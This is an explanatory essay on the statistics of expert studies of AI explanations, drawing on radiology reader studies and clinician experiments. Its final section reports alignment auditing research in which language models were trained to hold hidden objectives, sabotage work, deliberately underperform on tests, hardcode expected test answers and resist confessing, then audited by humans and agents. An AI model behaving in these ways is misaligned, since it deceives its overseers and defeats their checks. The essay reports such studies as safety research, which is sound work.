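The simplest way to analyse an expert study, pooling all the judgements and treating them as independent, can understate the standard error and produce too many false positives. Suppose two displays are equally good on average, and three analysts judge 300 transactions with each. The pooled analysis would put the standard error at about 1.8 points, when it is really 3.5, and would find a "significant" difference about 32% of the time instead of the intended 5%. With 1,000 transactions, the false-positive rate rises to about 54%, because the calculated standard error keeps shrinking while the real one hardly changes.

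Averaging each expert's results before comparing the experts can support conclusions about other experts, but not about other cases. Judd and colleagues credit the psychologist Herbert Clark with pointing this out in 1973, when he criticised language researchers for testing a few dozen words on many people and then drawing conclusions about words in general.

Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. They found that analyses that allow for only one of the two samples can, in extreme cases, produce at least ten times as many false positives as intended, such as 50% or more instead of 5%.

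A mixed model avoids this by estimating the variation between experts and between cases together, and standard statistics packages can fit one. With three experts, however, it will estimate the variation between experts very poorly.

*Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that a replication should use new stimuli as well as new participants, since the original result may depend on peculiarities of either. The second fraud study used new transactions but the same three analysts, so it could not show whether the first study's results depended on which analysts took part.

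### How small a p-value three people can give

An exact test shows the limits of a tiny sample without assuming much about the data. Suppose three analysts are 4, 6 and 11 points more accurate with display A than with display B. If the choice of display made no difference, each difference would have been just as likely to favor B. The team therefore averages the three differences under every combination of plus and minus signs and counts how many averages are at least as far from zero as the real one.

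Three differences have eight possible combinations of signs. Only two, all plus and all minus, give an average as large as 7 points in either direction, so the two-sided p-value is 2/8 = 0.25. Three people can't produce a lower p-value, even if all three improve by 40 points. The lowest possible p-value is 2/32 = 0.063 with five people and 2/64 = 0.031 with six, so a team needs at least six experts to get below 0.05, and with six, all of them must favour the same display.

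A t-test can give a much smaller p-value for the same data. It gives about 0.08 for gains of 4, 6 and 11 points, and about 0.007 for gains of 6, 7 and 8. It does this by assuming that gains across the profession follow a normal curve, which nobody can check with three numbers. If one analyst in five does much worse with the display, a sample of three will miss all such analysts about half the time.

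### Power and exaggerated effects

Power is the chance that a study will find a significant difference when a real one of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. With eight experts who each use both displays, a t-test reaches 80% power only if the true average difference between the displays is at least about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the experts' individual differences.

In the fraud example, that standard deviation includes both real variation between analysts and noise from the limited number of transactions. If each analyst judges 100 transactions with each display, the standard deviation is √(25 + 2,400/100) = 7 points, and eight analysts could reliably detect a difference of about 8 points. Unlimited transactions would lower the detectable difference only to about 6 points. Detecting half a standard deviation, or 3.5 points, would take 34 analysts.

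Real gains from explanations may well be small. Saliency maps added 0.8 points to the neurosurgeons' accuracy beyond what the model's prediction added, and explanations added 2.8 points to the dermatologists'. A study of eight people would usually miss effects of this size.

When such a study finds a significant effect, the estimate is usually too large. Suppose a display improves accuracy by 1.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points between experts, and many teams each test it on eight experts. If a team's results also have a standard deviation of 5, their average has to reach 4.2 points to be significant. The threshold will be lower for teams that happen to see less variation, but only about one study in nine will find a significant effect. In those that favour the display, the average gain will be about 4 points, nearly three times the true figure. About 3% of the significant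 results will wrongly show that the display reduces accuracy.

If only the significant results reach a journal, readers will think the display improves performance by 4 points. A team that plans its next study around that figure will recruit 15 experts, but it would need about 90 for 80% power to detect the true effect.

This probably helps to explain what happened when a large collaboration repeated 100 published psychology studies. About two-thirds of the attempts failed, and the successful ones often found smaller effects than the originals (Smith and Little, 2018, *Small is beautiful*). A significant result from eight experts is therefore better evidence that a display helps than of how much it helps.

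### What radiology already does

Radiologists, like the experts needed to compare explanations, are expensive and differ from one another. Researchers who compare imaging techniques therefore usually run a multi-reader multi-case study, in which several radiologists, called readers, interpret images of the same patients from each technique. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) describes free software for planning such studies, based mainly on a method by Obuchowski and Rockette.

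That method starts by summarising each reader's performance with each technique in a single number, often the AUC. It then models that number as a sum:

reader's AUC = overall average + technique + reader + reader's response to the technique + error

The errors are correlated because all the readers see the same patients. If the sample happens to include several patients whose disease shows up unusually well with one technique, every reader's score for that technique rises together. The method therefore estimates three covariances between errors: Cov1 for the same reader using different techniques, Cov2 for different readers using the same technique, and Cov3 for different readers using different techniques. For k readers, the variance of the average difference between two techniques is then

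(2/k) × [V(response) + V(error) − Cov1 + (k − 1) × (Cov2 − Cov3)]

where V(response) is the variance of readers' responses to the technique. As the number of readers grows, everything shrinks towards zero except 2 × (Cov2 − Cov3). This remainder corresponds to V(case)/n in the earlier formula, and only more patients can reduce it.

Hillis and Schartz demonstrate the method with a study in which five radiologists used two kinds of MRI scan to look for tears in the wall of the aorta. Of the 114 patients, 45 had a tear. The average AUC was 0.941 with one kind of scan and 0.897 with the other. The difference of 0.044 was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.0517), and its 95% confidence interval ran from slightly below zero to 0.088.

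They then used the variances from that study to plan another one with 80% power to detect a difference of 0.05. The new study would need 170 patients with six readers and 213 with five. With three readers, even 2,000 patients would not be enough. An analysis that treated the readers as the only ones of interest would need considerably fewer patients, but its result would apply only to those readers.

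Hillis and Schartz ask researchers to state whether their claims apply to readers in general or only to the readers in the study, and complain that too many papers leave this out. They recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for a general claim. For studies with fewer, they suggest limiting the claim to those readers, which can still be a useful first step.

The choice of claim matters a great deal when there are few experts. If three analysts judge 300 transactions with each display, and the variances are the same as before, the standard errors are:

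| Claim about the display | Terms that count | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| It helps these analysts with these transactions | V(rest) | 1.6 points |
| It helps these analysts with transactions like these | V(rest), V(case) | 2.0 points |
| It helps analysts like these with these transactions | V(rest), V(expert) | 3.3 points |
| It helps analysts like these with transactions like these | All three | 3.5 points |

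For the second claim, a measured gain of 5 points would be 2.5 standard errors from zero, which is normally significant. For the last claim, the same gain would be only 1.4 standard errors away, which is far from significant with three analysts.

Researchers already use multi-reader multi-case studies to test AI. A systematic review led by Zhao covers such studies from 2014 to early 2024 that compared radiologists' cancer diagnoses with and without AI assistance. In *Reader Study Designs and Analysis*, a tutorial from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Gallas (2022) explains that the analysis accounts for variation among both readers and cases, so that results generalise to other readers and cases. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), first issued in 2012, gives non-binding recommendations for testing software that helps radiologists detect disease.

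Interpretability researchers could use much of this method unchanged. They would compare two displays instead of two kinds of scan, and show the model's prediction with both. The method also works with sensitivity and specificity, so experts don't have to give confidence ratings. If teams published their variance estimates, others could use them to plan how many experts and cases they need, as Hillis and Schartz did with the MRI study.

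In the usual design, readers interpret every patient with both techniques. This works less well with explanations, because experts keep what they learn from them. Hillis and Schartz's software also covers four other designs, including one in which each reader uses only one technique. That design avoids the problem but needs more readers.

### The argument for small studies

Smith and Little argue that a study with few participants can be reliable. They point out that Hermann Ebbinghaus tested only himself when he discovered how memories fade over time, and that studies of vision often have two or three participants and replicate well. They regard a study in which four people each complete hundreds of trials as one experiment and three replications.

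In one simulation, four people each completed 400 reaction-time trials in each of four conditions, and the number of people who had a particular effect varied. Analysing each person separately detected the effect more than 90% of the time in those who had it. A standard analysis of the group average detected it almost every time if all four had the effect, but only about 30% of the time if even one did not. The group analysis also did not reveal that the people differed, which might have been the most interesting finding.

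The same approach can give very strong evidence that a display helps three particular fraud analysts. If the display made no difference to any of them, each would have a 2.5% chance of showing a significant gain with it. The chance that all three would do so is 0.025 × 0.025 × 0.025, or one in 64,000. This is far below the exact test's minimum of 0.25 because the individual tests use the hundreds of judgements behind each analyst's average difference, while the exact test uses only the three averages.

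These results are much weaker evidence about the profession as a whole. Even if the three analysts were a random sample and all three benefited, the 95% interval for the share of analysts who benefit would run from 29% to 100%. Smith and Little give the example of an effect found in 10 of 12 participants, which they call fairly replicable. The interval for that result runs from about 52% to 98%. Neither result shows the size of the average benefit, which could be zero or negative if the remaining analysts do worse with the display.

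Smith and Little accept that estimating a population average takes more participants, but they think researchers care about such averages too much. They ask what a population average means when nobody has said exactly who belongs to the population. This criticism is reasonable for experiments on whichever students were available, but it is weaker when a team has written an eligibility rule and a hospital wants to know whether to buy a display for everyone eligible.

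The variance formula helps explain why small studies work well in vision research. Trained observers tend to respond very similarly to simple patterns of light, so V(expert) is close to zero and a few people are enough. Professionals probably differ more in how they respond to explanations, as the dermatologists seemed to.

Smith and Little recommend more participants when each person can provide only limited data, or when taking part changes what the researcher is trying to measure. Both problems are common when experts evaluate explanations. To detect a rise in one analyst's accuracy from 80% to 85% with 80% power, a team would need about 900 transactions with each display. At 50 seconds per transaction, that is 25 hours of work across both displays, during which the analyst would probably learn a lot about the model.

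Experts do not count as separate replications if they all see the same cases under the same conditions, as the eight sleep scorers did.

Small studies are most useful for finding out whether an effect can occur at all, or how it comes about. If three experienced analysts each judge several hundred transactions and all of them miss more frauds with a certain display, a retailer has good reason not to give it to those analysts, and to test it on others before relying on it. But the retailer can't work out from this study how many more frauds a team of 50 would miss.

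A team with three or four experts can learn more by giving each one as many cases as they can manage and reporting each person's result with its own interval. If one analyst gains 9 points, another gains 7 and the third loses 6, the average gain of 3.3 points describes none of them. The team would learn more from asking the third analyst what went wrong than from the average.

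## What carries over to other experts, cases and workplaces

A precise estimate of the difference between two displays may still hold only where the team measured it. The variance formula accounts for variation among experts and cases like those in the study, but not for the effect of changing what they all shared, such as the hospital's patients, its software and the model.

Suppose hospital A compares heatmaps with similar past cases and finds that radiologists do 5 points better with similar cases, with a standard error of only 0.25 points because the study is so large. Suppose also that the true margin varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 3 points. Hospital A's own margin is then almost certainly between 4.5 and 5.5 points, but the 95% range for hospital B runs from about −3 to 13. Both hospitals may differ from the average, so the difference between their margins has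 a standard deviation of 3 × √2, or about 4.2 points, which testing more scans at hospital A would not reduce.

### From one hospital to the next

The step from "technique A beat technique B in this hospital" to "use A in the next" relies on five premises:

1. The experts in both hospitals respond to the displays in the same way.
2. They see the same kinds of case.
3. The model is wrong as often, and in the same way.
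4. The explanation looks the same on the screen.
5. Both hospitals measure success the same way.

No two hospitals match on all of these, but the second hospital can still choose A if the differences are too small to reverse the ranking. Some of the larger studies of clinicians show how big such differences can be.

### Experts who respond differently

Radiologists vary a lot in how much a model helps them. In data published in 2024, 140 radiologists estimated the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays, with and without a model's predictions. Without the model, their average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points on a 100-point scale. With it, the change in a radiologist's average error ranged from a 1.4-point decrease to a 1.3-point increase. Some of this range is due to chance, but after a correction for chance, the half who gained most still improved by an average of 0.47 points,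 while the other half got worse by an average of 0.36.

A hospital would like to know in advance which of its staff will benefit. The researchers combined years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools to try to predict which radiologists would benefit more. The radiologists predicted to benefit more improved by 0.07 points, while the others improved by 0.09.

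Skill without the model was also a poor predictor of how much a radiologist gained from it. Measuring skill and gain on the same cases can create a false relationship between them. Suppose a radiologist's usual error is 10 points, with or without the model, but bad luck raises it to 13 on the cases she reads unaided. If the team uses that 13 both to judge her skill and to calculate her gain, the model will seem to have helped a weak radiologist by 3 points. When the researchers measured skill on one set of cases and gain on another, the strong relationship they had found with a single set was no longer significant.

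Those radiologists saw only probabilities, so their results concern predictions. A 2022 experiment tested two kinds of explanation on 132 radiologists and 88 internal or emergency medicine physicians, all practising in the United States. Each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI, which was right about six of them. Some participants saw boxes around the areas that supported the diagnosis, a local explanation. The rest saw a typical X-ray of the suggested condition next to the patient's, which the researchers classed as a global explanation.

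| | Boxes | Typical X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Seconds spent on the advice when it was right | 19.0 | 22.7 |
| Seconds spent on the advice when it was wrong | 19.6 | 23.5 |

Boxes led to significantly better diagnoses when the advice was right, but who benefited depended on the AI's stated confidence. The boxes clearly helped physicians outside radiology only when that confidence was 80% or more, and clearly helped radiologists only when it was lower. Gaube and colleagues could not show that specialists and non-specialists respond differently to annotations, but the researchers in this study tested the difference directly and found it significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.04).

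If that pattern holds, a team that tested boxes on emergency physicians with a very confident model should expect the boxes to help radiologists less. But the pattern is complicated and comes from one experiment, so a hospital should want to see it replicated before relying on it. The participants were also young, with a median age of 30, and three-quarters were residents, so the results may not apply to a department of senior consultants.

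### Different cases

The advantage of boxes also depended on the X-ray. With correct advice about a hiatus hernia (part of the stomach pushing up into the chest), 97% of physicians who saw boxes were right, compared with 80% of those who saw a typical X-ray. For a rib fracture, the figures were 64% and 46%. Both groups scored 97% on a collapsed right lung, and physicians who saw a typical X-ray did slightly better on pneumonia in the right upper lobe, at 96% compared with 94%.

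Without the hernia and the fracture, the overall advantage of boxes would fall from 7.5 points to 3.7. A trauma unit might therefore gain much more from choosing boxes than a clinic that mostly sees pneumonia. But the experiment had only one X-ray of each condition, so the difference could be due to those particular images rather than the conditions.

How clear-cut the cases are may matter as much as the diagnosis. Ziadeh and Knoche note that people may skip the explanation, and even the prediction, when the data make the answer obvious, and look for help when the evidence conflicts. A study full of borderline cases could therefore show a large difference between two displays that few people would notice in routine work. Ziadeh and Knoche found only one study in their survey that reported how clear-cut its cases were.

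### Models that fail differently

Developers often provide explanations in the hope that professionals will notice when a model's reasons are bad. Regulators have relied on this too, calling for explanations as a protection against model errors. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether this works with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states.

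The clinicians read case descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. They judged two cases without a model, then six with model predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. Half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations. Accuracy without a model was 73.0%.

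| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The explanations made the bias visible. They highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Jabbour told MDedge, in *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy*, that the team had meant the fault to be obvious and was surprised that clinicians still relied on the model.

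The explanations recovered 2.3 points of the lost accuracy, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. A gain of 7 points would have undone more than half of the damage, so explanations may still help against bias, but the study shows that nobody should count on them. With the standard model, explanations made a difference of only 1.5 points, which could easily be chance. This agrees with smaller studies in which explanations added little to a good prediction.

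On these figures, the same tool could help one hospital and harm another. Suppose the model's bias affects 5% of patients in hospital A and 40% in hospital B, which treats many more elderly people. If clinicians responded as Jabbour and colleagues' participants did, the model with explanations would raise accuracy by 3.7 points in A (0.95 × 4.4 − 0.05 × 9.1) and lower it by 1.0 in B. Without explanations, accuracy would rise by 2.2 points in A and fall by 2.8 in B. The display with explanations is better in both hospitals, so the ranking carries over, but hospital B would do better without the model.

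Models can also make equally large errors with different consequences. The 140 radiologists' own errors fell by an average of 2.7 points when the model underestimated the probability of a finding by 20 to 40 points, and rose by 2.9 when it overestimated by the same amount. The direction of the error may not be the whole reason, because the X-rays differed as well. A model can only greatly underestimate a finding that is likely to be there. Still, a hospital can't predict how a model will affect its staff from the model's average error alone.

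The comparison between boxes and typical X-rays seems less sensitive to the error rate. Boxes did 7.5 points better than typical X-rays when the advice was right and 2.5 points worse when it was wrong, so on these figures they would do better overall unless the model was wrong at least three-quarters of the time. The 2.5-point figure is imprecise, and the loss could plausibly be as large as 11 points. Even then, boxes would do better until the model was wrong about 40% of the time. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, which is doubtful if the wrong advice is to send home someone with a collapsed lung.

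### Displays that share a name

Two hospitals that both say they use "heatmaps" or "written reasons" may show their doctors quite different screens. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* (2026) reports an experiment with 101 radiologists that varied only the form of GPT-4's advice. The radiologists did best with step-by-step reasoning. A ranked list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions, although doctors use such lists all the time. A supplier can switch a language model from one format to the other with one sentence in the instructions, and so could change the radiologists' results without changing the model.

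The boxes in the 2022 experiment were unusually good because three radiologists drew them to imitate a high-performing system, making them tighter when the AI's stated confidence was high. A technique that computes its explanations may mark half the lung or the wrong rib. The experiment shows the effect of well-placed boxes, so a hospital would have to check whether its own software places them equally well.

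### Different measures of success

Physicians' opinions of the 2022 displays would probably have given a hospital no reason to choose between them. Physicians who saw boxes did not rate the advice as significantly more useful and were no more confident in their diagnoses. However, they were right more often when the advice was correct, and they spent less time on it.

Counting only one kind of error can also hide harm. MDedge reports that the biased model in Jabbour and colleagues' study reduced clinicians' accuracy mainly by lowering specificity, meaning they more often diagnosed conditions the patients did not have. A hospital that monitors only missed diagnoses would notice little of this.

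Trust is an especially unreliable substitute for accuracy. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, a 2024 systematic review, covers seven studies of medical imaging. Explanations were associated with higher trust in four, had little or no effect in two, and gave no clear result in one. More trust is an improvement only if the model's accuracy justifies it. A good explanation should lower clinicians' trust when the advice is wrong, as explanations did in some of the studies in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*.

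### Counting studies and pooling them

A hospital can't tell from the mixed results in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* whether explanations help. The review only counts results across its 13 studies of clinicians' performance, and such counts are hard to interpret when studies are small. Even if explanations added 2 points everywhere, about nine of the 13 studies would report no effect if each had a 30% chance of detecting the gain.

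The two studies in which clinicians did worse are harder to reconcile with the idea that explanations give a small gain everywhere. If the studies are sound, explanations help in some settings and harm in others, and the average effect matters less than how much the effect varies between settings.

A meta-analysis can estimate both the average effect and how much the true effect varies between settings. It combines the measured effects, giving more weight to precise studies. Suppose it found that explanations raised accuracy by 2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points between hospitals. If the gains follow a normal curve, explanations would lower accuracy in about a quarter of hospitals, even if the researchers were certain of the average. To judge whether it is in that quarter, a hospital needs to know what the settings with losses have in common.

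### A matrix of tasks and methods

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a way to work this out from data. They imagine a matrix with a row for each real task, a column for each method, and the method's performance on the task in each cell. One cell might show how well a small decision tree helps doctors identify pneumonia in US patients under 30. An algorithm would find a few hidden factors that explain the pattern and use them to predict the empty cells, much as a film website predicts ratings for films a customer hasn't seen.

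In this invented example, the numbers are gains in accuracy over the prediction alone:

| Task | Heatmap | Similar cases | Written reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia on X-rays | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Melanoma in photographs | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Hairline fractures | 6 | 0 | ? |

In both complete rows, the gain from a written reason is half the gain from a heatmap plus a third of the gain from similar cases. If the same rule applies to fractures, we can predict without a test that a written reason would add 3 points (6/2 + 0/3).

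Two hidden factors would produce this pattern. One could be how hard it is to find the relevant spot, and the other how hard it is to judge what is there. A dermatologist can see the mole but has to judge it, whereas a hairline fracture is easy to recognise once someone points to it. The algorithm shows only that two factors are enough, so researchers have to guess what they are and test the guess.

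Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that whether results carry over may depend on how much time people have, what they already know, and whether they need to understand one decision or the whole model, among other things. They point out that very different jobs may be alike in these respects, as when preventing an error at a patient's bedside and removing abusive posts from a website both require a quick decision about a single case. They also think researchers could test these ideas cheaply with simplified tasks before going to experts.

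They expected the matrix to be expensive, because filling each cell requires a test in a real application. They called for shared collections of problems, such as clinical cases in which the doctor knows things the model doesn't, along with experts who have agreed to evaluate methods on them. These collections would need experts to remain available, whereas a machine-learning benchmark needs only data and a scoring rule.

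A matrix with ten tasks and ten methods has 100 cells. If two hidden factors explain it, researchers need at least 36 well-placed results to fill in the rest. With 12 experts per result, that requires 432 experts, unless some of them test several methods. The results would also be noisy. If 12 analysts each judge 100 transactions under both displays, each gain has a standard error of 2.8 points. The difference between two such gains then has a standard error of about 4 points, so a gain of 6 is only one standard error above a gain of 2.

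Published studies fill few of the useful cells. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* covers 82 studies, of which 55 used a single technique, 23 combined several in one system and only four compared techniques explicitly. Most rows would therefore have one entry, from which an algorithm could learn almost nothing. Combining results from different studies in one row is also difficult, because each study had its own model, participants and measure.

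The effects of boxes in the 2022 experiment suggest that the cell for "chest X-rays, boxes" would need different numbers for radiologists and emergency physicians, and again for confident and unconfident predictions. Splitting each task this way would turn 100 cells into 400.

### What studies leave out about their participants

A hospital needs a description of a study's participants to judge whether its own staff resemble them. Ziadeh and Knoche ask researchers to report separately the participants' knowledge of the domain, of AI and of data analysis. Only 12 of the 41 papers in their table tested the domain experts for whom the system was intended.

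Ziadeh and Knoche use such differences to explain some contradictory findings. Nine of the studies they collected found automation bias and four did not. In all four, domain experts did a task that matched their work. Many of the nine used crowd workers with no stake in the outcome, or gave experts an unfamiliar task. They conclude that much of the bias may come from participants having no reason to check the advice.

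That is plausible for crowd workers, but it can't be the whole explanation. The 220 physicians were doing a familiar task, and when the advice was wrong, only about a quarter of their diagnoses were right. Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians also followed a biased model when assessing the kind of patient they treat. Neither group was treating real patients during the study, so they too may have checked less carefully than they would at work. Only a study in a working hospital could measure the difference.

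*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* sorted participants by the knowledge grid and found 116 groups in its 82 studies. For most groups, the researchers did not report what participants knew about AI. Only nine groups clearly had knowledge of both medicine and machine learning. Some papers described participants only as "medical experts".

The same review reports an average of 34.5 participants per study, but a few large studies raise that average. Twenty-one of the quantitative studies, about half, had 16 or fewer participants, and only six of those listed the small sample as a limitation.

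Ziadeh and Knoche recommend objective indicators of expertise, such as education, role, certificates and years of experience, because people's ratings of their own knowledge may be wrong. These indicators are more informative than the label "medical expert". But years of experience did not predict how much a model helped the 140 radiologists, so a reader who knows every participant's career may still not know whether the results apply to her colleagues. A hospital can get better evidence by having a few of its own staff read a few dozen cases with each display. That won't measure a small difference between displays, but it may show that the staff use a display quite differently from the people in the study.

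### What a mechanism can carry over

An average doesn't show why a display helped or failed, and a second workplace often needs to know why. Suppose explanations had an average effect of zero on fraud analysts at one retailer. An observer might have noticed that the analysts stopped reading the explanations after the first morning because the listed features were already at the top of their screen. A second retailer could then check in an hour whether its own screen has the same layout. Or the observer might have noticed that the analysts read every explanation but misunderstood half of them, in which case the second retailer should look at training.

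Jabbour and colleagues' result also leaves open whether the clinicians didn't look at the explanations or looked without realising that the highlighted areas were irrelevant. MDedge notes as a limitation of the study that other clinicians might have understood the explanations better. If understanding was the problem, radiologists should do better with the same images, but if the clinicians never looked, radiologists with a long reading list might do just as badly. Recording where people look, or asking them afterwards what the image showed, would help to show which happened.

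Experiments can also show why a result occurs. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, while information about the patient did. They attribute the lack of improvement to radiologists giving the predictions too little weight and wrongly treating them as independent of their own assessments.

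The second mistake is to count the same evidence twice. Suppose one patient in ten has pneumonia, and a radiologist sees a shadow that multiplies the odds by four. The model's warning is based on the same shadow, and on its own it would also multiply the odds by four. If she treats the two as independent, the odds rise from 1:9 to 16:9, a probability of 64%. Because the warning adds no new evidence, the correct odds are 4:9, a probability of about 31%.

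A radiologist who has noticed a shadow on a scan could see from a heatmap that the model relied on it too, and so avoid counting it as evidence twice. A fraud analyst who has noticed a foreign card could use a list of features in the same way. If so, explanations should help most when the expert and the model use the same evidence. Other teams could test this in a bank or a hospital, with different people and a different model.

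The researchers in the 2022 experiment propose another mechanism, which they call simple trust. Physicians who saw boxes agreed with the advice more readily and after less thought, whether it was right or wrong. This would explain why boxes helped with correct advice, and it implies that boxes are risky wherever the model is often wrong. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the measure of simple trust combines agreement and speed, and so partly restates the results it is supposed to explain. The experiment also had too few cases with wrong advice to show that boxes did harm.

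Interviews alone would probably not have uncovered this, since nothing in the physicians' ratings suggested that the type of explanation affected them. People can describe what they found confusing or what they skipped, but they are often unaware of what changed their minds. A team that wants to find a mechanism that applies in other settings should therefore compare what experts say with a record of what they did, such as how long they kept each explanation open and whether they changed their answer afterwards.

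## AI researchers and AI agents as the expert users

Radiologists and fraud analysts use explanations to make decisions about patients and payments. But most people who use techniques for looking inside language models are AI researchers who want to find out what a model has learned, for example whether it flatters people or favours one country in policy discussions. Their work is hard to score because nobody has a list of everything a language model picked up in training, whereas a hospital can often confirm a diagnosis later.

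### Auditing games

An auditing game avoids this problem by planting the answer. One group of researchers trains a model to have a hidden objective or habit and not to admit it. Other people, who don't know what the first group planted, then investigate the model with a given set of tools.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model's hidden objective was to do whatever the automatic scorers used in training would rate highly. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. One of the tools was a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into a large number of features, many of which match a recognisable concept. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) describes teams identifying the objective by inspecting these features.

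The game shows that teams of people can find a planted objective, but it is weak evidence about any one tool. The 95% interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%. Suppose the organisers had randomly given sparse autoencoders to two of the four teams. If those two had succeeded and the other two had failed, the two-sided p-value would still have been 0.33. With eight teams, four in each group, a perfect split would give 0.03. If teams choose their own tools, the comparison is even weaker, because the people who pick sparse autoencoders may be those who have used them for years.

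The four teams also investigated the same model, so the game had only one case, and another objective might have suited other tools. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a second game from 2025, by Taylor and colleagues, in which access to inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Organisers can't easily collect more cases from the same people. Once a team knows the answer, a new round needs another model with a different secret of similar difficulty.

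*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent game in which a single researcher audited five models, three of them trained to sabotage work at Anthropic, the AI company where the test took place. He classified all five correctly within two hours, with help from an auditing agent, a language model that tests another model on its own and reports what it finds. The agent's summary and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. The researcher found the other two by reading individual conversations that the agent had rated as most concerning.

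He does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, so his expertise is not in doubt. But he is also a co-author, and the team had not trained the saboteurs to hide. The result shows that the agent needed his help, but because nobody tried the task without the agent, it doesn't show how much the agent helped him.

### Agents as auditors

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) argues for replacing human auditors with AI agents. People differ in skill and can play each auditing game only once, and Anthropic considers it nearly impossible to recruit enough experts for a statistically meaningful result. An agent can start the same game from the same state hundreds of times, so researchers can give it a tool in half of the runs and compare the success rates.

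When Anthropic tried this on the game by Marks and colleagues, a single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Tools for looking inside the model and for searching its training data were important for winning. However, Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agent, so the agent may succeed less often on a new game.

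Sheshadri and colleagues extended the approach from one model to 56. They planted each of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests, in four models. Two of the four learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from invented documents describing it. In each pair, they used a stronger method on one model to stop it from confessing.

The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller language models. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it had an extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. Each set-up had 896 runs, 16 for each model under investigation.

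| What the agent had in addition to chat | Runs in which it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion: the model continues raw text outside a chat | About 35% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling: the model writes the user's next message, with a second model writing many prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling: the agent chooses the first words of the model's reply, with a second model writing many prompts | 51.6% |
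| Summaries and transcripts from an automated tester called Petri | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering: altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools uses the model's internals. They were no better than plain chat until a second model supplied varied prompts and ran them all, so the benefit came largely from how the prompts were generated and run.

Five of the tools read or alter the model's internal activity. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, these five raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 points. The best two each beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours, which a tool with no effect would do by chance about 40% of the time.

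Sparse autoencoders had one clear success. On a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found this scepticism in 8 of 16 runs with them and 1 of 16 without. But the researchers had used that model, along with 11 others, to tune their tools, and prefilling with a second model's help succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools whose output contained good clues often didn't help the agent. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion on its own, the agent never used it. In other runs, noisy output distracted it from questions that would have worked. Sometimes the agent saw the clue but couldn't interpret it. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent responded with general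 questions about puzzles and coding.

A researcher who had checked only whether the clues were present would have rated these tools too highly.

### How many experts an agent counts as

Sixteen runs by one agent are more like 16 attempts by one expert than like 16 experts. The number of experts in the variance formula is still one, so more runs can't show whether a tool would help a different agent. This limitation doesn't matter to a laboratory that will use only that exact agent.

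The number of behaviours also limits precision. A tool that greatly helps with some audits and does nothing for others could plausibly have a benefit that varies between behaviours with a standard deviation of 30 points. With 14 behaviours, the standard error of its average benefit across behaviours in general would then be at least 8 points, compared with about 2.3 points if all 896 runs per set-up were treated as independent. The best tool's 22.5-point lead over plain chat is convincing with either standard error, but a 6-point lead would be convincing only with the smaller one.

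An agent can start each run with no memory of the last, whereas the sleep scorers remembered what the explanations had taught them, and rotation could only reduce the effect of that. Researchers can therefore test every tool on the same models without any tool benefiting from easier cases or from what the agent learned earlier.

### Planted behaviour and natural behaviour

A planted secret may be easier to find than a habit that a model acquired in ordinary training. *The Model Organism Lottery* compares models that show the same behaviour equally strongly but learned it in different ways. The performance of a technique varied greatly with the training method. A research team's choice of training method could therefore make a tool look good or bad, much as the choice of payoff could determine which of two fraud displays looked better.

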